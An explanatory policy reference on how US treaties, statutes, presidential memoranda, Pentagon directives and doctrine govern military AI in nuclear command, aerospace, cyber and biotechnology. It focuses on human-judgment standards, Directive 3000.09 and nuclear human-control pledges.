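# Policy frameworks for military AI in nuclear command, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology

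## What is a governing framework, and why do these four fields need one?

Military AI is software that does work for armed forces that once required human judgment, such as detecting a missile in noisy radar data or finding a way into an enemy's network. In four fields, a single error could cause very large harm. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state relies on to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. Aerospace includes combat aircraft, satellites and missile defence. Military cyber operations attack or defend computer networks. For most armed forces, biotechnology means protective research, such as work on vaccines and detectors, though much of the same knowledge could help someone cause disease.

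A governing framework is a treaty, law, directive or doctrine that names a use of AI, sets conditions on it, binds those who deploy it and provides for someone to check compliance. Many documents about military AI don't meet this definition. A strategy paper or a minister's speech may promise responsible use, for example, but neither would give an investigator a standard for judging anyone's conduct after an accident.

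### The layers of rule

A treaty is the most binding kind of framework. It is law between the states that ratify it, and changing it requires their consent, which usually takes years of talks. Leaving is much quicker: the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would quit the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned a whole class of missiles since the 1980s, and it was out by August.

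Statutes come next, and in the United States only Congress can change them. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so a new rule on military AI can become law within months if enough members want it, but can be delayed indefinitely if they don't. A president cannot repeal a statute alone but can revoke a predecessor's orders at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* draws this contrast from research done for Congress.

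Those orders include executive orders, presidential memoranda and, for defence and intelligence, national security presidential memoranda (such as NSPM-11, on AI). According to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), a directive's legal force depends on its substance, not its label, and it stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a later president acts. Congress may also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*.

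The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) turns law and presidential orders into working rules through documents called issuances. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs directives, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. An under secretary or equivalent official signs instructions, which set policy within one area, and manuals give detailed procedures. The Washington Headquarters Services' *Frequently Asked Questions About DoD Issuances* describes issuances as binding on every part of the department to which they apply.

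The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), in force since 20 January 2026, sets a timetable of 160 working days for a new issuance, 98 for a substantive change and 51 for a cancellation, not counting drafting. If no part of the department objects, the chief of staff of the office responsible for a rule may approve its removal. For urgent matters, the department can issue a directive-type memorandum, which takes 91 working days and expires after two years unless extended. The Secretary can also set policy by memorandum outside this process, and the public cannot read those memoranda on the department's website.

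Memoranda can put AI into service quickly. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed one that starts a pilot of AI tools for classifying documents, with a first capability due within 180 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The standard timetable for an ordinary new issuance is 160 working days, or about 224 calendar days, so the tool should be running before an issuance about it could be completed.

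Military doctrine, the official teaching on how forces should fight, is looser. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Department* reproduces the joint definition, under which doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application", so a commander with a good reason may depart from it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues joint doctrine, the services write their own, and revisions tend to come every few years.

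A political declaration has no legal force, so a government can abandon it or stop honouring it at any time. Governments still take care over the wording. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military use of AI called for human control over decisions on nuclear use. The final text does not mention nuclear weapons, and Shanahan does not explain why the sentence was removed.

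Contracts with suppliers come last because each binds only its own parties, though they are stronger than declarations in that courts will enforce them. Their terms change when both sides agree to an amendment or when the government writes new conditions into its next purchase. For example, a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to put "unbiased AI" terms into new purchases of language models and, where practicable, to add them to existing contracts before renewing an option. A supplier that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, which leaves out much of the software that matters in these four fields. The Pentagon negotiates terms for those systems itself, and in May 2026 it signed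 agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks, as ExecutiveGov reported.

### Analysing, recommending and acting

AI can analyse information, recommend an action or take the action, and a rule that suits one of these roles may not cover the others. For example, *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (Lavelle, 2025) reports that planning the day's flights for P-8 patrol aircraft that are tracking submarines usually occupies a couple of officers in each squadron. If a squadron gave this job to an AI system, the system could list which aircraft and crews are fit to fly (analysing), propose the schedule (recommending) or issue it (acting). The first two uses are decision support, because an officer still makes the decision.

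A squadron that lets the system issue schedules can keep a person involved in two ways. With a human in the loop, the system issues a schedule only after the officer approves it. With a human on the loop, the system issues the schedule automatically every evening while the officer watches and can stop it, so if she is on the telephone when it goes out, the crews fly a schedule that nobody has checked.

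Neither arrangement guarantees that she is paying attention. Automation bias, which researchers have studied in experiments, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Suppose the system has produced forty sound schedules in a row, and the forty-first sends a crew back up without enough rest. The officer stopped looking at rest hours weeks ago, so she approves it, and the error goes through even though a human was in the loop the whole time. Shanahan expects the tendency to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short, information is ambiguous and stress is extreme.

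Public debate is mostly about machines that act, especially those that could launch weapons, but Shanahan is more worried about AI used for analysis. AI in intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and ordinary information networks will shape what leaders believe is happening, and they may not know that AI was involved. Requiring a human to approve every launch doesn't solve this problem, because that person would be relying on information that software had already filtered.

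### What the four fields share, and where they differ

Decisions in most of these fields must be made quickly. Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. A president considering it may have "mere minutes", in Shanahan's words, although other nuclear decisions could allow days or weeks. Missile-defence crews can have less than those few minutes, and malicious code can cross a network before anyone has read the first alert. In biology, however, research takes months or years, and decisions become urgent only once a disease is spreading.

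In all four fields, harm can spread or be impossible to undo. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Pathogens and some malware copy themselves. The NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military, began in Ukrainian accounting software in 2017 and crippled shipping and drug companies around the world. A mistake by an aircraft would usually have smaller effects, unless it destroyed another state's aircraft during a crisis.

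Secrecy makes errors harder to find, sometimes even for insiders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan notes that few studies have tried to assess AI across everything that feeds into nuclear decisions. When one state finds a fault in such a system, its rivals are unlikely to hear of it, even if their own systems have the same fault.

There are also few real events to learn from. Civil aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and regulators acted on what they found. No two states have fought a nuclear exchange, and according to Shanahan no model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. Decades without a nuclear accident of this kind provide some reassurance about the old equipment but very little evidence about recently installed software.

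The main reason to want rules in place before military AI is used in these fields is that the first accident might be a catastrophe. In most industries, a regulator can study accidents and write the rules afterwards. Some rules written without that experience will be wrong, however, and a bad rule could keep out a tool that makes war less likely. Shanahan, who favours great caution, accepts that AI could make relations between nuclear powers more stable by improving early warning and the safety of warheads.

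The fields differ in how much a military can test in advance. Software that flies an aircraft can go through thousands of simulated flights and then real ones, and a cyber tool can run on a closed practice network, but a military can test nuclear command only in pieces.

The four fields also differ in who owns the technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their governments control nearly everything involved in using them. Companies and universities build many of the tools for cyber operations and biology, and outsiders can often buy or download them. A rule that applied only to armed forces would therefore miss most users of these tools.

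The AI's role also varies. In an aircraft or a network, it may act by itself. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes proteins, genomes or other molecules, but somebody still has to make them in a laboratory.

### Four tests for a gap

Because these fields differ so much, the following sections apply the same four tests to each use of AI. Does an instrument name the use? Does it state a condition that someone could check? Does it bind those who deploy the system? Does someone outside the programme check? These tests are this reference's own, derived from the definition of a governing framework, and have no official standing. A "no" marks a gap but doesn't prove that the use is dangerous, and four "yes" answers don't prove that people obey the rule. The tests cover only published text, so a classified rule may fill an apparent gap.

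AI-assisted software development at the Pentagon is a good case to test them on because it is routine and the rule is recent. At 9:04 one morning in May 2025, a P-8 aviator asked Lavelle for a tool to help with the flight schedules. By 12:40 p.m., Lavelle had sent back a working application of more than 5,000 lines, all written by AI models from OpenAI and Google. The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) has covered this kind of work since 8 September 2026.

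The instruction names the use in a full paragraph on AI in software development, and it sets conditions that an auditor could check. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Developers may not enter non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems.

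Other conditions are less strict. All AI-written code must go through the "same or similar" review as handwritten code, but outside the critical functions the paragraph does not require a person to do the review. For Lavelle's tool, someone would first have to decide whether scheduling crews is safety-critical. If it is, an auditor could confirm that a human approved the code but, as with the forty-first schedule, could hardly tell whether the human read it. A reviewer who took as long as Lavelle took to build the tool would have to read about 23 lines a minute.

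The instruction does well at specifying whom it binds. It covers the military departments, the combatant commands, the defence agencies and the rest of the department, whatever the software costs. Developers stay fully accountable for AI-written code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that personnel "could be on the hook if things go badly". Software developed with research money, from basic research up to prototypes, is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Any part of the department may request an exception through an internal portal, but the instruction itself contains no criteria for granting one. Contracts bind suppliers to the rules. For instance, a company that provides an approved AI service must guarantee that it will not use government data to train outside models.

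Outside review is the weakest part. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is in the Pentagon but independent of the programmes it examines, reports on how systems perform in realistic conditions, though only for designated programmes. For other software, the Department of War has each military department or agency run its own operational evaluations, along with periodic independent government tests for ways to break in. A scheduling tool for one Navy squadron would almost certainly not be designated, so the Navy would run the operational evaluation itself.

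## What do US rules on military AI now require?

The Pentagon's software instruction governs how developers write tools with AI. Presidential memoranda and Directive 3000.09 set the general rules for using AI in operations. The memoranda apply to every national security agency, while the directive covers weapons that can select or attack targets by themselves. President Trump replaced the main memorandum in June 2026 and gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive. No report of a new version had appeared by 2 December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest one available to the public. Under that text, a weapon that chooses its own targets needs two rounds of approval from senior officials unless an exemption applies. Software that only advises the people choosing targets does not need either round of approval.

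### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, usually called NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It told agencies to adopt AI quickly and called for a companion framework to govern risky uses. The framework prohibited some uses, including taking humans out of the loop in presidential decisions on nuclear weapons, and allowed "high-impact" uses if agencies took a minimum set of precautions.

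A use of AI was high-impact when the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, safety or civil liberties, among other things. For example, software that ranked sixty buildings by how likely they were to hide missile launchers would have qualified if planners recommended strikes on the top five largely because of the ranking, even though the software itself fired nothing. The White House wanted agencies to weigh such a tool's benefits against its risks, check its data, test it, train and oversee the people using it, and keep monitoring it. Agencies also had to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses, though they could set up a waiver process for critical missions.

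Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", so the framework was also rescinded. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with ideological mandates and fostered dependence on single suppliers. The complaint about suppliers is hard to reconcile with the text of NSM-25, which told a purchasing group to help less experienced companies compete and to secure access to a wide range of AI systems, though agencies may have acted differently in practice.

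NSPM-11 has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. "Adaptation" means using commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and customising it or building in-house where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. "Assurance" calls for testing and for reliable, robust, steerable and controllable systems, and is also meant to stop any company from switching off or altering a system that the forces depend on. "Accountability" keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. It also bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. These are the only uses the public text explicitly forbids, and none of them concerns the use of force.

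Two of the assurance terms, controllability and steerability, suggest human control but are loosely defined. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An air-defence battery that fires by itself could meet this definition if its crew can watch it and shut it off, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. It might qualify even if the crew can step in only after the first shot, since the definition has no time limit. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. The definition doesn't specify whose objectives these are or how closely the system has to follow them. A tester would need a number or a procedure for each term, and NSPM-11 leaves those to later documents.

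Those documents had deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026. The main ones for military use were these:

| Due | Task | Who had to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | Secretary of War |
| 3 September | Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
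| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not named |
| 3 September | Plan secure computing centres and a test range for AI | White House science adviser and budget director |
| 3 October | Standardise methods for testing and evaluating AI | Secretary of War, through the National Security Agency's director, and the Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | The same three officials |
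| 3 October | Speed up buying of advanced models from several suppliers | Secretary of War and intelligence chiefs |

The governance policy matters most for decision support because it replaces the high-impact rules. Its drafters must keep it consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with the budget office's memorandum on AI in civilian agencies. That memorandum has its own high-impact category and minimum precautions, so the policy could restore much of what Trump revoked. The drafters could also leave those provisions out, because consistency is required only "to the extent appropriate".

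The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, biology or offensive cyber operations. Its classified annex may cover any of them. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but came with a framework that the public could read.

Observers disagree about how much changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considered it alongside an executive order on AI security from the same month and saw a more cautious administration than the one that took office in 2025. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break", because the memorandum stresses testing, steerability and controllability. He is right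 about the aims, but the list of prohibited uses, the minimum precautions and the inventory are gone. Those gave an inspector much more to check than an instruction to be robust does.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current public version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The update left the core of the directive the same, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive binds every part of the department and applies from a weapon's design to its use in combat.

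The U.S. Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems by who selects the target. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a drone sent to attack three particular missile launchers that an operator has marked on a screen is semi-autonomous, even if it flies there and times its attack without help. If the operator instead sends it to search a valley and attack any launcher of that model, it is autonomous, because the department does not accept a type of vehicle as a specific target group. A drone built to work both ways needs the same approval as an autonomous one.

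The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or any system that is not a weapon system. It therefore excludes unarmed surveillance drones and AI agents that break into enemy networks. Across the four fields, it clearly covers only armed aircraft and missile defence.

Most decision support is outside too, at least on the ordinary reading of "weapon system". According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's Claude model reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. These reports do not establish that AI picked the school, but a review of the weapon would not have caught this kind of error, because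 the weapon may have worked as designed.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the central standard, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The U.S. Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", but it sets conditions that partly clarify the term. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and deactivate its functions. Testing must be realistic and include an adversary who adapts.

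The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often read it that way. The Pentagon has encouraged this misreading. An official told NOTUS that, according to the directive, autonomous capabilities have always had a human operator "in the loop", but the phrase does not appear in the directive. The directive also includes a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human action, which would be unnecessary if a person had to approve each attack. The official may have been describing current practice accurately, but that practice can change without a change to the directive.

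The human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. In the valley example, the operator might know from recent reconnaissance that no civilians live there and that the only launchers belong to the enemy. Releasing the drone for twenty minutes would then involve real judgment, even though she never sees the launcher it destroys. Few reviewers would call her judgment appropriate if she released it for two days along a busy road, but the directive does not define where the limit lies between those two cases.

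### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. The policy under secretary and the Vice Chairman must approve it again before it enters operational use, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

At the early stage, reviewers look mostly at designs and plans. They check that the design allows human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and reduces the probability and consequences of failure. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the later stage, they check that tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also check that someone is monitoring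 for changes in its data or surroundings and that the legal review is complete. The reviewers also confirm that any AI follows the department's ethical principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an audit that found some projects had not aligned their requirements with related guidance.

The U.S. Department of Defense requires programmes to reduce the chance and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level, while the weapon still does its job. The reviewers decide what is acceptable. If a later change to the algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment takes the weapon outside the earlier approval, it must go through both reviews again.

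Four kinds of system can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that protect crewed platforms or occupied bases from sudden or massed attack, and that select only objects as targets, not people;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against objects.

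Crews defending a ship or base may have seconds to react. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Weapons exempt from senior officials' approval still need testing and a legal review. Programmes must document why the exemption applies, but they need not send that determination to the senior officials. A working group advises on whether a weapon needs approval when a military department or agency asks, so the officials might never review a drone that its programme wrongly classed as semi-autonomous.

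In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive them. The directive sets no test for urgency and no expiry date for waivers. A waiver lifts only the review requirements, so the human-judgment standard, the testing rules and the separate duty to carry out a legal review still apply. Legislative text in the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would amend the part of the US Code on the armed forces to require notice of waivers.

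The directive does well on the four tests for the weapons it covers. It names those weapons, sets conditions and binds everyone in the department. It is weaker on checking, because the reviewers, though they do not run the programmes, all work in the Pentagon, and the directive does not require them to publish their decisions.

### The overdue update

NSPM-11 requires the Secretary of War to make the directive consistent with the four pillars and the chain of command. It does not require him either to keep or to drop the human-judgment standard. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would offset those risks if the update compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. His office listed questions about preventing attacks on US troops by their own weapons, protecting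 civilians in countries that host US forces, and briefing allies. He asked for answers by 26 June.

The deadline was tight even for a modest revision. There were about 62 working days between 5 June and 3 September, but the standard timeline for a substantive change is 98, so work that began on the day Trump signed would have run into late October. Lateness alone is therefore weak evidence of a dispute over the contents. The lack of a public announcement also does not prove that nothing has changed inside the department, since Hegseth may have used an unpublished memorandum.

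How much the text needs to change is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for updating the definitions because people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about a revision because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions to use force into law.

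### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026, without an announcement, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the only public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the new edition in June, and NDTV carried their account.

A new chapter on the future describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and anticipates others "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This reference calls that a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders remain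 responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future, so the statement does not contradict the doctrine, but it offers little assurance about later years. The official did not say which decisions count as critical. The chapter does not authorise anyone to field a weapon, and a fully autonomous weapon would still need the senior review unless the updated directive removes it.

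### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee has added rules on autonomous weapons to its version of the annual defence authorisation bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but its text would also turn the directive's review process into law and ban AI from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

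Several provisions are more specific than the directive. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, so that an investigator could reconstruct why a drone attacked one vehicle and not another. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Another requirement, that humans keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force, came from Senator Mark Kelly, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

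The bill would also cover some decision-support systems. NOTUS reports that it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would extend the directive's standard to planners and their software. The standard would be vague for planners too. The bill specifies what controls and records a weapon must have, but not how long a planner must spend on a recommendation or what she must know before accepting it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for much of the testing, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

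None of this was law in mid-November 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, summarises the legislation's progress. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a motion to move towards debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against, and senators had not returned to the bill since. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters in November, including one from Defense Daily (*Kaine*), that he expected the bill and the defence spending legislation to "get resolved at the same time".

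If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic majorities. Reed, who co-wrote the Senate language, is in line to chair the committee, so the provisions could come back. But the Pentagon would have at least several more months under rules it can rewrite by itself.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robotic systems across the forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that a four-star officer would lead it, alongside the 11 existing combatant commands. The command is still a plan, which the Pentagon calls Project Agincourt. A 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*,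 sets deadlines of 31 December for talks with Congress, 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability.

Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that an existing law already lets the president establish one and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. If the request is refused, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, but more limited buying powers.

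Autonomous Warfare Command would fit awkwardly into Directive 3000.09. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons, certifying their operators and arranging legal reviews, while other combatant commanders answer mainly for how they use the weapons. The new command could do both jobs. The senior review would still apply to it, because the directive covers the whole Department of Defense, but an updated directive would have to specify who certifies the command's operators and tests its drones. If the command did its own testing, the people under orders to field drones quickly would also judge whether the drones were ready.

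## Which rules keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons?

No treaty requires a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have each promised that a human will. In December 2024, a related statement of policy became US law. China's promise covers only the decision itself, while the American, British and French promises also cover the information behind it.

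### Nuclear command and NC3

In US doctrine, nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising that authority. Shanahan lists five functions of command: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces to carry out those decisions. Software that spots a missile is part of NC3 and serves the monitoring function, but it has no authority.

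Some systems that inform nuclear decisions are outside NC3. A surveillance drone over a conventional battlefield might film troops loading what look like nuclear shells. Its footage could reach the president within the hour, even though nobody tested the drone as nuclear equipment.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later at the White House, says people misstate the US position as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout NC3, especially in early warning, and would reserve for the president only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

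### The pledges of 2022

In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended restricting the technology in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and McGuire suggested that the government say so publicly. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea weird. The American pledge went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out an administration's nuclear policy, "almost because they had bigger fish to fry", he said.

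In the Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warnings and assessments that a president relies on, and "executing" covers the sending of orders. The promise applies only to "critical" actions, without specifying which ones those are. Software that removes forest fires from a satellite's heat readings might count as critical, because a mistake could hide a launch, or it might be treated as routine data cleaning.

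The wording also leaves a gap for decisions made between the start and the end of a nuclear war. McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision but expects that "all bets are off" afterwards and that AI may make many of the later decisions. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official at the National Security Council, imagines a president approving one broad option, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike the targets. He says no US nuclear delivery system can do this today. If one could, a lawyer might argue that the president's single approval satisfied the Review.

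Britain and France made their pledge in a joint paper with the United States, submitted to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The three countries promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The pledge therefore applies to any kind of automation, but "control and involvement" is a looser requirement than a human in the loop, and a human on the loop might satisfy it.

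All of these are statements of policy, which no court could enforce.

### The 2024 framework and the US-Chinese statement

The framework under NSM-25 turned the American pledge into an instruction to agencies by banning them from taking humans out of the loop in presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. It was stronger than the Review because an official who ignored it would have been disobeying the White House, but it lasted only about nineteen months.

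On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi says the United States had worked towards this for a couple of years. Shanahan calls the result a nonbinding agreement. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only included the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. He still considers it a win, and McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

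The sentence covers much less than the American pledge of 2022 because it omits "informing" and "executing". A state could let AI detect an attack, judge it genuine and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a leader made the choice. Neither side offered a way to verify compliance. Vaddi says that anyone trying to put the statement into practice would have to learn how each military is integrating AI, information that both keep secret.

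### Section 1638 and the bills that might follow it

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation act is the only US statute known to directly address AI in the use of nuclear weapons. The first of its two parts is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal effect. It favours the considered use of AI in early warning, planning and the modelling of nuclear weapons, as long as this does not put strategic assets at greater risk (U.S. Congress, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*).

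The second part makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress listed three safeguards: the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. A missile crew turning its launch keys is one such action.

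Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, announced in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that section 1638 was the first US policy on AI in NC3 and ensured that final authorisation stayed "firmly under human control". The Review came two years earlier, so section 1638 could at most be the first statute. Its wording is also weaker than Encode suggests. It uses "should not" rather than the stronger "may not", requires no official to report on anything, and protects the execution of the president's decisions without requiring that the president reach them free of AI's influence.

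The fiscal 2026 act seems to have added nothing on the subject. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, including a duty to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09. None of the provisions they describe in detail concerns nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act's nuclear provisions, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, covers missile numbers, bombers and new warheads, but not AI. Both summaries could have missed a minor clause.

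The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would go further by banning AI in launch decisions, a ban that members of both parties sought in 2023. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. Under the committee's bill, software could still choose which cities or missile silos appear in the options a president sees, subject to the bill's general standard of human judgment.

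### What survives in US policy

Section 1638 is still in force, and a president cannot repeal it. The sentence in the 2022 Review also formally stands, because the Review predates NSM-25 and was never guidance under it. But it records a previous administration's policy, and by early December 2026 no reports had appeared that the Trump administration had repeated or withdrawn it. The same is true of the statement with China, which either government could abandon without revoking it. Only the framework's prohibition has clearly ended, and the public text of NSPM-11 contains no replacement.

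Officials have said more than the documents guarantee. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, told senators that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Shanahan quotes this as the kind of clear assurance leaders should give. Cotton's testimony is good evidence of what the command intended, but a successor could take a different view without breaking any rule.

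Press accounts can make the position sound firmer than it is. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) describes a general promise to adopt AI faster without breaking the constitutional chain of command, though its headline suggests a presidential pledge on nuclear weapons.

Older safeguards do not depend on AI policy. The US military has long used coded locks on nuclear weapons and required two people for critical tasks. Vaddi says that in recent decades designers have put more emphasis on controls that stop a weapon from working without authorisation and ensure that it works when authorised. These controls are a strong defence against a program that tries to launch a missile, but they do not prevent a president from giving a valid order based on wrong information.

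### From sensor to launch order

In the American process for responding to a missile attack, satellites first detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles. Officers assess whether the warning is genuine. Senior commanders and advisers then join the president in an emergency conference and present options prepared in advance. If the president chooses one, staff send a coded order, which crews authenticate before firing. The process also relies on maintenance to keep the equipment working and on cyber defence to keep intruders out.

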